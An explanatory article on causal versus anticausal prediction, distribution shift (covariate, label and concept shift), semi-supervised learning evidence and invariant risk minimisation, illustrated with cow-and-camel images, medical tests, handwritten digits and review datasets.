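# Causal, anticausal and agnostic relations between inputs and labels, and invariant risk minimisation

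## Prediction across changing environments, and the causal terms it needs

A classifier is a program that predicts a label from an input, such as a species from a photograph or a diagnosis from a scan. It learns from examples and usually does well on new examples that resemble them. Out-of-distribution generalisation is the harder task of predicting accurately when conditions differ from those of training, such as in another hospital, with another camera or in another year. Invariant risk minimisation is a training method from 2019 that aims to do this. It is based on an idea from the study of causes, that some relations between input and label are stable because of how the data came about, while others only reflect where the data happened to be collected.

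*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with a classifier trained to tell cows from camels. In its training photographs, most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels stand in deserts. The classifier reaches a low error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, so it fails when shown a cow on a sandy beach. The link between landscape and animal is a spurious correlation, one that holds in training but changes across environments.

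The failure in that thought experiment also happens in practice. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave photographs of cows to a commercial recognition service. It returned "cow" with 99% confidence for an animal in an alpine pasture. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but no animal. They then measured the effect using images from camera traps, the fixed, motion-triggered cameras that biologists use to watch wildlife. Their network got 19% of images wrong at locations it had seen in training and 41% wrong at new ones, though the region and the species were the same. Cropping each image to the animal cut these error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double, so the scenery around the animal is probably not the only cause.

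Newer models than those 2018 networks have the same fault. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 124 real pictures with a misleading cue, such as an umbrella in sunshine, which suggests rain. No model got more than 37.9% right, while random guessing would get 40.7%. The same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The 124 pictures all began as errors of GPT-4o, one of the models tested, so the selection explains some of the low scores. Newly generated images with the same cues are a somewhat fairer test, and on these the models still scored 30 to 50 points below their ordinary scores. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to remove the links that models learn between objects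 and backgrounds.

### Environments and risk

Write X for the input, Y for the label and f for the predictor. An environment is a set of circumstances under which someone collects data, and each environment e has its own joint distribution of inputs and labels, P^e(X, Y). A loss function ℓ scores a single prediction, for instance 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The risk of f in environment e is then

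R^e(f) = the average of ℓ(f(X), Y) over P^e(X, Y).

We can't compute the true risk directly because we don't know the distribution and have only a sample from it. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the usual way to train a model, pools all the examples and picks the f with the lowest average loss on them. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022) set out the theory behind ERM in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*. If the class of candidate functions is not too rich for the number of examples, then with high probability the true risk is not much above the training error.

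The theorem assumes that the data are independent and identically distributed, meaning that every example, past or future, is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. This rules out any change of environment. Cows on beaches are then as rare after training as they were during it, so missing all of them barely raises a classifier's error rate. If the assumption fails, the guarantee no longer holds, even with a million more training photographs of the same pastures.

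The common practice of shuffling data also tends to hide the problem. The NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST, a popular benchmark drawn from it, shuffled the data so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling makes the two sets more alike but discards the record of what varies from writer to writer. Suppose that cows stand on pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The difference is evidence that the background is unreliable, and pooling the pictures removes that evidence.

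A stricter goal than a low average is a low worst case:

R^OOD(f) = the maximum of R^e(f) over all environments e.

Here "all" covers hypothetical environments as well as the training ones. Arjovsky and colleagues even include one in which someone has switched off the Sun. The larger the set of environments, the fewer relations hold in all of them, and if everything may change at once, no predictor can do well. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, make the same point about adapting a model to new data, which is impossible without some assumption about how the distribution changes. We therefore need to state what may change and what may not, and causal models provide a way to do this.

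### Graphs, equations and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The arrow A→B means that if someone forced A to a different value and held everything else fixed, the distribution of B would change. A structural equation model has one equation per variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and random noise. Authors often write these equations with ":=" instead of "=" because the right-hand side determines the left, not the other way round. An intervention replaces one of the equations and leaves the rest unchanged.

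A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues has three variables:

- X₁ := noise with variance σ²
- Y := X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ := Y + noise with variance 1

The graph is X₁→Y→X₂, so X₁ causes the label Y, which causes X₂. The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20.

A least-squares regression on equal amounts of data from the two environments, which is ERM with squared error, gives X₁ a weight of 1/16 and X₂ a weight of 15/16. The large weight on X₂ is sensible because X₂ is a copy of Y with only a little noise added. The mean squared error is about 0.94, against 15 for predicting that Y equals X₁.

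If an intervention replaces the third equation with X₂ := 1,000,000, Y does not change, because X₂ does not appear in its equation. But the regression now predicts a value near 937,500, while the rule that uses only X₁ does exactly as well as before. If interventions may set X₁ and X₂ to anything while the noise in Y stays within fixed bounds, that rule is the only linear one whose worst-case risk is finite. However, it was sixteen times worse than the regression in training, so whether to prefer it depends on how important it is to guard against interventions like the one on X₂.

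### Three graphs and two factorisations

Treat the whole input as a single variable, and three basic graphs can lie behind a statistical dependence between X and Y.

In X→Y, the input causes the label, as a weather station's altitude affects its average temperature. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues call prediction in this direction causal (*On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, 2012). In Y→X, the label causes the input, as pneumonia causes a cough, and inferring the disease from the cough is anticausal prediction. In X←Z→Y, a third variable causes both. For example, countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per head, presumably because wealthier countries spend more on both chocolate and science, so we would not expect subsidising chocolate to produce more laureates. When Z is unobserved, it is called a hidden confounder.

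All three graphs can produce the same joint distribution of X and Y, even though they imply different effects of interventions. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen explain that data on X and Y from a single environment therefore cannot distinguish the graphs without further assumptions. This may be why people disagree about which graph describes ordinary classification tasks. Some hold that labels produce inputs, others that annotators produce labels from inputs, and others that something hidden produces both.

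Whatever the graph, probability theory allows two ways of splitting up the joint distribution:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y).

A joint distribution of two variables can be factored in either order, and both factorisations are always correct, but they behave differently when the environment changes. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen compare weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The spread of altitudes differs between the countries, but the distribution of temperature at a given altitude should be much the same, since the physics is the same. In the factorisation P(altitude) P(temperature|altitude), only the first factor therefore changes between countries. The other factorisation, P(temperature) P(altitude|temperature), has no such stable factor to reuse in the second country.

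### Kinds of shift

The usual names for changes between environments refer to these factors.

Covariate shift means that P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a clinic might see older patients than before, with the same risk of disease at each age. This is the mildest case for a predictor, but it can still cause errors, because a model trained on finite data may fit badly where training inputs were scarce, and the new inputs may fall there.

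Label shift means that P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia classifier trained on data from a period when 0.1% of patients have the disease. By January, it flags 5% of patients. The disease has the same symptoms as before, but more patients have it. This changes how likely a patient with a given symptom is to have pneumonia. If, for illustration, 90% of patients with pneumonia cough and 10% of other patients do, a coughing patient has pneumonia with a probability of about 0.9% when the prevalence is 0.1%, and about 32% when it is 5%.

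Because P(X|Y) is fixed in this case, the classifier's error rate for each true label is fixed too. We can therefore estimate the new prevalence from those error rates and the share of new patients the classifier flags, without any new labels, and then reweight the training data to match.

The third kind is a change in P(Y|X) itself, which many authors call concept shift. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for cases where P(X) does not change, such as when a revised treatment protocol alters what a patient's features imply. As the cough shows, label shift normally changes P(Y|X) too, so the looser usage overlaps with label shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes an exception when the input fully determines the label. P(Y|X) then cannot change with prevalence, and the assumptions of covariate shift and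 label shift can both hold. For example, the correct label for a sharp photograph of a cow is still "cow" if cows become rarer.

Real changes often affect several factors at once. Butler and colleagues think this happens more often than not in healthcare. A hidden confounder can cause it. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the distribution of an unobserved common cause changes, P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can all change with it. The distribution of X and Y given the hidden variable stays fixed, but that is of little direct use to someone who cannot observe the variable.

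### Conditional independence

Two variables A and B are conditionally independent given C if, once C is known, learning B doesn't change the probability of A, that is, P(A|B, C) = P(A|C). Across a whole population, taller people know more words, because very short people tend to be children. Among nineteen-year-olds, height doesn't predict vocabulary, so the two are independent given age. Causal graphs imply statements of this kind. In a chain A→C→B or a fork A←C→B, A and B are dependent but become independent given C. In a collider A→C←B, A and B are unrelated causes, and conditioning on their common effect C makes them dependent.

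Let E stand for the environment. Covariate shift assumes that Y is independent of E given X, which means that P(Y|X) is the same in every environment. Label shift assumes that X is independent of E given Y. One can also require stability only for a representation Φ(X), the features that a model computes from the input before its final prediction step. Y is then independent of E given Φ(X), which means that once the features are known, knowing the hospital or the country adds no information about the label.

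Background colour fails this test in the cow pictures. In the two countries, 80% and 90% of cows are on pasture and the rest are on sand. If cows and camels are equally common and 90% of camels are on sand in both countries, a picture with a sandy background shows a cow 18% of the time in the first country and 10% in the second. The animal's shape ought to do better, and invariant risk minimisation is roughly a search for features that pass the test.

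A graph helps only if it also places the environment, E, correctly. If the environment directly affects only the inputs, as in E→X→Y, then P(Y|X) is stable. If it directly affects only the labels, as in E→Y→X, then P(X|Y) is stable. But Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitors there give different readings for the same patient. Illness still produces the readings, as in Y→X, but P(X|Y) has changed because the environment affects the step from illness to reading. In the story, reweighting the old data, a standard correction, did little, and the right fix was to recalibrate the measurements.

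Someone who has data from a few environments and must predict in another therefore needs to know which relations between inputs and labels they can trust to hold there, and whether they can work this out from the causal graph.

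## The anticausal view: labels produce inputs

When someone writes the digit 7, the intention to write it produces a hand movement, which leaves a mark on paper. A program then receives an image of the mark and has to output "7". Schölkopf and colleagues used this example in 2012 to argue that digit recognition is anticausal. The label Y is the digit the writer intended, the input X is the image, and Y causes X (Y→X). They thought such tasks were common throughout machine learning, even though predicting a cause from its effect sounds unusual.

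The example is simplified. In *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) point out that a brain state moves the hand, and "7" is a name for a large set of such states, some of which lead to a 7 with a bar through it and some to a 7 without. Also, the label in a dataset often comes from an annotator who looked at the finished image, which is why other people draw the arrow from image to label.

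### Independence of cause and mechanism

Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism, P(effect|cause), contains no information about the distribution of the cause, and vice versa, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. Their example is gene splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin genetic sequences. The sequences differ between species, but the splicing machinery may well be the same. They also assume no hidden confounder.

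The word "independence" is a little confusing here, since a cause and its effect are of course statistically dependent. The claim is about the two distributions, considered as objects that someone might have to describe. Von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, give the exact version, which uses Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. For Y→X, the condition is

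K(P(X, Y)) = K(P(Y)) + K(P(X|Y)), up to a constant.

Describing the two factors together takes as much space as describing them separately. No program can compute K in general, so people usually work with special cases.

A special case shows why the condition fails in the anticausal direction. Let Y be uniform between 0 and 1, and let X := Y². The distribution of Y contains no information about the squaring function. But X is concentrated near 0, where the squaring curve is flat, and a tenth of its values fall in the lowest hundredth of its range. The best predictor of Y from X is √X, which is steepest in the same place, so the distribution of X contains information about the predictor. If we knew only that Y was uniform and that X was an increasing function of Y, we could recover the whole predictor from unlabelled values of X, because the share of them below any x is √x. *Towards Causal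 Representation Learning* (2021) describes a more general result, in which a measure of dependence that is zero in the causal direction must be positive in the anticausal one.

Lopez-Paz (2016), in *From Dependence to Causation*, notes that the assumption fails when the effect is a function of the cause's distribution. For example, the price of precious stones depends on how they are distributed in space. Von Kügelgen and colleagues add that some mechanisms may have evolved together, and that a hidden confounder can influence both factors.

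*Causality in the human niche* (2025) makes a more general criticism, separating two versions of the principle. In the interventional version, changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. This fails in systems where no physically possible intervention targets a single mechanism. In the statistical version, learning about one mechanism gives no information about another. This fails because similar things tend to work in similar ways. Correcting a predictor after a shift in the labels requires only the interventional version, while the prediction about unlabelled data requires the statistical one.

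### When the labels shift

As the cough example showed, label shift changes what an input implies about the label. To see how to correct for this, take a medical test that comes back positive for 90% of people with a disease (its sensitivity) and for 10% of people without it (its false positive rate). If p is the share of people who have the disease, Bayes' rule gives

P(disease|positive) = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)).

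The probability of disease given a positive test is 0.9 at a prevalence of 50% but only 0.5 at a prevalence of 10%. A classifier that learned P(Y|X) in the first population would be badly overconfident in the second, even though the test, and so P(X|Y), has not changed.

This is why Schölkopf and colleagues recommend modelling P(X|Y) first and then deriving P(Y|X) from it. That is hard for images, since it means modelling what every possible picture of a 7 looks like. But if we already have a classifier that outputs good probabilities, and we know the old and new prevalence, we can adjust its outputs without retraining. We multiply each probability by the ratio P′(Y)/P(Y), where the prime marks the new population, and rescale so that the results sum to 1. In the example, the ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the disease and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for its absence. The old probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 both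 become 0.18, which rescales to 0.5 each.

If the new prevalence is unknown, the method of Lipton and colleagues can supply it. Call it q. The share of positive results should then be 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), so a clinic that sees 18% positives can solve for q and get 10%. With more than two labels there is one such equation for each predicted label ŷ,

P′(ŷ) = the sum over all labels y of P(ŷ|y) P′(y),

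and together they form a linear system. The values P(ŷ|y) come from labelled data that the modeller held back from training, and the left-hand sides come from unlabelled new data. The classifier may be inaccurate or badly calibrated, and the estimate will still converge to the right answer as the data grow. Epidemiologists had a version of this in 1966, as Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper, and newer methods such as the *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) start from the same system.

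The method needs three things to hold:

- P(X|Y) is the same in the old and new data.
- Every label in the new data also appeared in training.
- The equations have a unique solution, which they don't if, for example, the classifier flags ill and healthy people equally often.

A poor classifier that barely meets the third condition makes the estimate of q less precise. With the test above, an error of one percentage point in the share of positives shifts the estimate by 1.25 points. With a sensitivity of 55% and a false positive rate of 45%, the same error shifts it by 10 points.

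The first condition is the main concern. Suppose prevalence is 10% but a faulty batch of tests has doubled the false positive rate to 20%. The clinic then sees 27% positives, and the equation gives a prevalence of about 21%. The clinic could not detect this mistake from the share of positives alone. Schölkopf and colleagues sketched ways to tell from unlabelled data whether P(Y) or P(X|Y) had changed, but these rely on strong assumptions, such as the input being a function of the label plus Gaussian noise.

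### What unlabelled inputs can teach

The principle's most testable consequence concerns semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Unlabelled inputs provide information only about P(X), while the aim is to estimate P(Y|X). So they can help only if P(X) contains information about P(Y|X).

If X causes Y, the principle implies that unlabelled inputs don't help to predict Y. For example, a long list of soil temperatures doesn't tell a gardener at what temperature seeds germinate unless it also records which seeds germinated. If Y causes X, unlabelled inputs can help. Two species of bird with different wing lengths will produce two humps in a chart of wing lengths, and the dip between them is a good place to put the boundary, even before any bird has been identified. A few labelled birds are then enough to show which hump belongs to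 which species.

Practitioners of semi-supervised learning had relied on ideas like this for years. The cluster assumption is that inputs in the same cluster share a label, and low-density separation is the assumption that the boundary between classes runs through regions with few inputs. Schölkopf and colleagues observed that both assumptions link P(X) to P(Y|X), which makes sense for anticausal problems but would be a coincidence for causal ones.

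Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, later worked out how fast learning proceeds in each direction. They measured excess risk, the loss beyond that of the best possible predictor, after training on m labelled and n unlabelled examples from the same distribution. Leaving out constants, it shrinks like

- k/m if X causes Y, where k is the number of values that X can take, and
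- (k′ + 1)/(m + n) if Y causes X, where k′ is the number of labels.

The first formula does not include the number of unlabelled examples. The second adds it to the number of labelled examples with equal weight, although in a simulation each labelled example was more useful than each unlabelled one.

These rates depend on recovering each label's distribution from the mixture, which is not always possible. For example, if 18% of medical test results are positive, the prevalence could be 10% with the test described above, or 18% with a perfect test. Unlabelled results cannot distinguish these cases, however many there are, so the label-shift method needs labelled data from the old population. Bell-shaped distributions are easier to separate, but some labels are still needed to identify which class each one represents. Unlabelled data can therefore help when the structure is anticausal, but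 this is not guaranteed. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite a case with only two bell-shaped classes in which the cluster assumption made predictions worse.

The prediction that unlabelled inputs won't help in a causal problem also needs a qualification. Von Kügelgen and colleagues explain that these inputs add no information about the right output for any given x, but they do show which values of x are common. If the model is too simple to fit well everywhere, it can use this information to fit the common values more closely and so lower its average error. A small improvement on a causal dataset would therefore not refute the principle, which makes the prediction harder to test.

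### The evidence from 2012

Schölkopf and colleagues reanalysed published comparisons of semi-supervised and ordinary supervised learning, sorting the datasets by causal direction and checking where unlabelled data had helped. They counted a dataset as anticausal or confounded if at least one feature was an effect of the label or shared a hidden cause with it. They counted it as causal if they believed the dependence between features and label was mainly due to the features causing the label. They classed the rest as unclear. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021), which extends the test to language datasets, gives two examples. Predicting Boston house prices from features of the neighbourhood was classed as causal, and predicting breast cancer from laboratory measurements was classed as anticausal.

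The first comparison covered eight benchmark datasets with 100 labelled examples each. Semi-supervised methods improved accuracy on most of the anticausal or confounded datasets, but did not significantly improve it on the only causal one. However, these methods had access to the test inputs during training, which might help regardless of the causal direction. They also weren't extensions of the ordinary classifiers they were compared with, so the unlabelled data may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

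The second comparison, of 26 datasets from a public repository, avoids both problems. It used self-training, in which a classifier labels the unlabelled examples and then retrains on them. Without unlabelled data, this method is identical to the ordinary classifier. Self-training reduced errors on several of the anticausal or confounded datasets but did not significantly reduce them on the three causal ones.

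The regression results, where the target is a number, are the clearest. Schölkopf and colleagues judged seven of 31 datasets to be anticausal, nine to be causal and 15 to be unclear. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156), but usually improved results little on the nine causal ones (p = 0.6523).

The first p-value comes from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test and is the smallest two-sided value possible with seven datasets, 2/2⁷ or 0.0156. It shows that all seven results went the same way, but not how large the improvements were. The high p-value for the causal datasets doesn't prove that unlabelled data are useless there, but having too few datasets doesn't fully explain it, since nine consistent improvements would have given a value of 0.0039.

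The results match the prediction in all three comparisons, and for regression they sorted the datasets before the analysis. But there were only four causal classification datasets in total, the sorting was by their own admission subjective, and about half of the regression datasets were left out as unclear. They also didn't test directly whether the improvement was larger in one group than in the other. They called the analysis preliminary, which seems right.

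The grouping matters more for deciding which graph is correct. Because anticausal and confounded datasets share a category, a benefit from unlabelled data is evidence against a purely causal structure, X→Y, but does not distinguish Y→X from X←Z→Y. All of these results are compatible with the view that hidden factors produce both images and labels.

### Causes and effects together

Many real problems have features that are causes of the label and others that are effects. A doctor who predicts heart disease may know a patient's age and smoking habits, which are possible causes, as well as symptoms and test results, which are effects. Applying the theory requires sorting these features, but *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) suggests that in medicine, risk factors and symptoms might be fairly easy to tell apart.

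Von Kügelgen and colleagues extended the theory to this case. Write C for the causes and S for the effects. The causal factorisation is

P(C, Y, S) = P(C) P(Y|C) P(S|Y, C).

By the independence principle, P(C) contains no information about the other two factors, P(y|C) and P(S|y, C), so learning more about the ages of patients in general doesn't help with diagnosis. But unlabelled patients also provide information about how symptoms vary with the risk factors, P(S|C), which equals the sum over y of P(y|C) P(S|y, C). Diagnosis depends on both factors in this sum, so unlabelled data can improve the prediction for a given patient, but only through P(S|C).

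Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore replaced the cluster assumption with a conditional one, that patients share a label if their effects, *given* their causes, fall in the same cluster. Suppose that a blood reading rises with age in everyone but is always somewhat higher in people with a disease. A healthy 80-year-old and an ill 40-year-old may have the same reading, so clusters of readings alone are of little use. But healthy and ill patients lie along two separate lines when their readings are plotted against age. In a similar artificial example, the researchers found that standard methods, which look for clusters in all features at once, would get nearly half the labels wrong.

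The results on real patients were less clear-cut. With 20 labelled and 200 unlabelled patients, the method that fits one curve per label reached 71.9% accuracy on a heart disease dataset, against 52.6% for logistic regression on the labelled patients alone. On a diabetes dataset the figures were 65.9% and 62.6%. But a standard semi-supervised method that ignored causal direction reached 74.6% on heart disease, although it did worse than logistic regression on diabetes. Two other methods based on the same theory did worse than logistic regression on heart disease, probably because they assumed the wrong shape for the distributions. Swapping the causes and effects made the new methods worse, which is perhaps the best sign that the direction matters, but the paper gives no figures for this.

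### Searching for the cause

So far, we have used the anticausal view to adjust a predictor. Kilbertus and colleagues go further and argue that learning a direct function from effects to causes is often the wrong approach if we want a model to work in new conditions.

They reason that mechanisms in nature tend to be continuous and to apply everywhere, so a model that has learned one may keep working on inputs unlike those in training. The inverse of a simple function can be much harder to learn or compute. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but no efficient method is known for factoring the product on an ordinary computer. In other cases, a tiny change in the effect corresponds to a huge change in the inferred cause. They concede that many inverses don't have these problems and that anticausal learning often works well, especially when we only want a broad property of the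 cause, such as which digit someone wrote.

Their alternative is to guess a cause, simulate its effect, and compare the result with the observation. To classify a photograph of a cat, a program could render three-dimensional models of many objects from every angle until one matches the picture, then return that object's name. It would use an ordinary classifier to choose which objects to try first. Physicists already do this to estimate the masses of colliding black holes, by simulating the gravitational waves for hundreds of thousands of settings and comparing them with the recorded signal.

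Kilbertus and colleagues prove that with a deterministic causal model and a finite list of possible causes, this search always finds a cause of the observed effect if there is one. They add that a slightly altered image of a cat could not fool such a classifier into seeing a teapot, because rendering a teapot never produces an image of a cat. The proof is simple because the search tries every possible cause. But most of the difficulty lies in meeting its assumptions, since someone has to supply an accurate causal model and a real photograph has endless possible causes.

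The claim that the classifier cannot be fooled also has a gap, because a careless 1 and a careless 7 can leave exactly the same mark. The search then returns whichever digit it finds first. Choosing sensibly between them requires knowing how common each digit is, so shifts in P(Y) matter again. Kilbertus and colleagues do discuss Bayesian inference, which takes these frequencies into account, as one form of the search. They cite other people's experiments as support and report none of their own.

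### Which features of an image are effects

Features in a photograph can have different causal relations to the label. The wheels are there because a car is there. The asphalt is more like a cause, since cars tend to go where there are roads. In *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*, Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues (2016) asked whether features of the object itself are generally effects of the object's presence, and whether this is detectable from photographs alone.

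They trained a neural network on artificial scatterplots to recognise whether the horizontal variable caused the vertical one or the reverse. On 100 real pairs of variables with a known direction, it was right 79% of the time. They then took about 99,000 photographs containing 20 kinds of object. For each photograph, they computed 512 visual features with an image-recognition network and used another network to score how strongly each kind of object was detected. They plotted every feature against every object's score and gave the scatterplots to the network trained to recognise causal direction. For each object, they picked out the 1% of features that looked most like causes of the object and the 1% that looked most like effects.

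To find out where in the picture a feature came from, they blacked out the object and measured how much the feature's score changed. Among the top 1% of features, the scores of the apparent effects changed more than those of the apparent causes for all 20 kinds of object. Among the top 20%, this held for 16 kinds. They found no consistent pattern for the background, which fits the idea that it contains both causes, such as roads, and effects, such as shadows.

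Lopez-Paz and colleagues put the probability of the 20-out-of-20 result arising by chance at about one in a million. This estimate treats the 20 objects as separate trials, but they share the same photographs and the same 512 features, so the true probability is probably higher. More seriously, the scores are all computed from pixels, and the second network was built on the first network's features, so any causal direction in the scatterplots is at best an indirect trace of what happens in the scene. There was also no independent record of which features were causes. The results therefore support the anticausal view of objects but are far from proving it.

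If the anticausal view is right, restricting a predictor to the causes of the label can exclude useful features. In the three-variable example with X₁→Y→X₂, using only causes was safe because interventions could set X₂ to anything. In a photograph of a cow, it would mean keeping the pasture and discarding the cow's shape, which is an effect of there being a cow. But that shape is much the same in every country, so for anticausal data it may make more sense to look for features whose distribution given the label is stable.

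## The causal view: annotators produce labels from inputs

A photograph in a training set usually has a label because someone looked at it and chose one. A different photograph could have led to a different label. On this view, the input causes the label (X→Y), and image classification is causal prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues make this case at the end of their 2019 paper, in a fictional dialogue between two graduate students, Eric and Irma.

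When Irma brings up the anticausal view of digit recognition, Eric disagrees. He thinks most supervised learning is an attempt to predict how human annotators would label an input. Dataset makers often ask several people to label each item, which brings the label closer to a fixed function of the input. If annotation is nearly deterministic and works the same way in every environment, P(Y|X) is stable and ERM should do well. Irma adds that this would explain why ERM is so good at supervised learning.

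P(Y|X) is stable as long as annotators behave alike in every environment, even if they are all equally careless. If the labels are also deterministic given the input, a predictor could in principle make no errors in any environment. Such a predictor is optimal in all of them, so minimising the average error no longer conflicts with looking for an invariant rule. In the three-variable example, regression relied on the effect X₂ because the cause X₁ predicted Y poorly. If Y had been exactly equal to X₁, regression would have given X₁ all the weight.

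Eric's argument applies only where the label comes from the input, and Irma lists cases where it doesn't. The target for an X-ray may be the result of a biopsy on the same patient rather than someone's reading of the X-ray. In self-supervised learning, a model predicts one part of an input from another, such as a hidden patch of a photograph from the rest, without any annotator. Unsupervised methods may try to recover the factors behind an image, such as its lighting, which means reversing the process that created it. In all these cases P(Y|X) may change between environments, and Irma expects searching for invariance to help. Accepting Eric's argument for annotated data is still a large concession for a paper that proposes an alternative to ERM, since annotated datasets were the standard test of image classifiers.

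### What the label refers to

The dispute is partly about what "label" means. For a handwritten 7, the label can be the digit the writer intended or the digit a reader sees. For a medical scan, it can be a radiologist's opinion or the patient's actual condition.

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest a test: if digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the label, then the image causes the label. Adding a stroke to a scanned 1 may make a reader call it a 7, but it does not change what the writer meant. The same image therefore sits in the middle of a chain:

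intended digit → image → digit read

The anticausal view describes the first arrow, and the causal view describes the second. They conflict only over which of the two digits the dataset records. That choice also affects what counts as a mistake. A post office wants the digit the sender intended, so a program that copies readers' errors will misdirect letters.

### How real datasets got their labels

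Each writer in the NIST digit collection was asked to fill in a form with entries for 130 digits, 13 of each kind, according to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025). Each digit was chosen before it was written, which supports Y→X. But NIST, the US standards institute that published the collection, describes the labels as hand-checked, so a person's reading of the image also influenced the final label. The collection has only 113 digits per writer on average, possibly because some entries were illegible. If so, the image also affected which examples were kept.

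For the MNIST digits, it makes little difference whether the label records the digit the writer intended or the digit an annotator read. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that people can read essentially all of the images, so the two almost always agree. An earlier collection from the US Postal Service contains a fair number of digits that people cannot recognise, and annotators would have had to guess what the writers intended.

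The NIST digits also show that the order of events does not determine which factor is stable. Yadav and Bottou explain in *Cold Case* (2019) that the original training digits came from 2,000 Census Bureau employees and the test digits from 500 high school students, whose writing made a substantially harder test. The students wrote the same ten digits differently, so P(X|Y) changed. People presumably read a given mark the same way in both sets, except perhaps for marks that one group uses for a 1 and the other for a 7. P(Y|X) was therefore probably the more stable factor in this shift, even though the label came before the image.

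ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Its makers searched the web for pictures of each category and then had people verify the results. The search affected which photographs entered the collection but did not alter their pixels, so it is not an arrow from label to image, even though the word "cow" came first. The verification step supports X→Y, because a verifier would reject the picture if someone had edited out the cow.

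Selecting which examples to include in a dataset can also create problems, whether the inputs cause the labels or the labels cause the inputs. Castro and colleagues give curated benchmarks as an example of data where inclusion depends on both the image and the label. Inclusion is then a collider, which can create misleading associations among the included pictures. For instance, if a dataset is collected with a search engine that ranks typical pictures first, cows on pasture will be even more common in it than in other photographs.

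The causal direction can vary even when the same person writes a product review and chooses its star rating. In *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*, Lyu and Jin (2023) distinguish three ways for the label to arise. A reviewer may choose a rating and then write a text to justify it (Y→X), or describe the experience, weigh the pros and cons and then settle on a rating (X→Y). In other datasets, an annotator reads the text and infers the writer's rating, which is also X→Y.

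Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to work out from finished reviews whether the text or the rating came first. They scored the sentiment of each sentence from 1 to 5, then compared the star rating with two predictions:

- the average of all the sentence scores, which they took as a sign that the text came first
- the midpoint between the most extreme score and the last one, which they took as a sign that the rating came first, because quick judgements of an experience tend to depend on its peak and its end

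By this measure, the text came first in 56% of Yelp reviews, 54% of Amazon reviews and 39% of app reviews. But these percentages are weak evidence about how often each order occurs. The method assigns each review to whichever formula fits better, so it would probably produce two groups even if all reviewers worked in the same way. A reviewer could also weigh up the whole experience and choose the stars before writing, and nobody asked the reviewers what they had done.

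In medicine, the causal direction between input and label can depend on how doctors obtained the label. Castro and colleagues compare two labels for the same image of a skin lesion. If a doctor looks at the image and labels the lesion benign, suspicious or malignant, the image causes the label. A biopsy result indicates whether the lesion is cancerous, which affects how it looks, so predicting that result from the image is anticausal. Labels that researchers extract from radiology reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as the scan.

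When radiologists outline a tumour on a brain scan, the outline is an effect of the scan. A model trained on these outlines learns to draw as the radiologists do, and their outlines may differ from the true extent of the tumour. The preference labels used to train language models have the same limitation. A rater reads two answers and marks the one that seems better, so editing an answer could change the label. The model learns what raters prefer, and they may prefer a wrong answer.

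Even when the input clearly causes the label, annotators in different places may label differently. Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift. Two hospitals may use different grading scales, or one may employ senior radiologists and the other trainees. The same scan then tends to get different labels, so P(Y|X) changes although X causes Y. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution without assumptions about how the annotators differ, and someone may have to recalibrate the labels or redo some of them. Eric's assumption that annotation is the same everywhere therefore needs checking for each dataset.

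### Causal direction in language tasks

Jin and colleagues, in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, sorted language tasks by how people collect the data. Under their rule, if someone produced one of X and Y from the other, the one that came first is typically the cause. Summarisation and grammatical parsing are causal, because people write summaries and mark up grammar after reading the text. They class inferring an author's characteristics from a text as anticausal, and also inferring the sentiment of a review, though the later work on star ratings makes the classification of reviews doubtful.

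Some tasks can be causal or anticausal, depending on how the data were collected. For SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, annotators received a passage and wrote questions about it, so the answer came first. For Natural Questions, a similar dataset, the questions were search queries and annotators found the answers afterwards. Developers often combine such datasets without considering the causal direction. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) repeats the advice that people who collect language data should record this direction.

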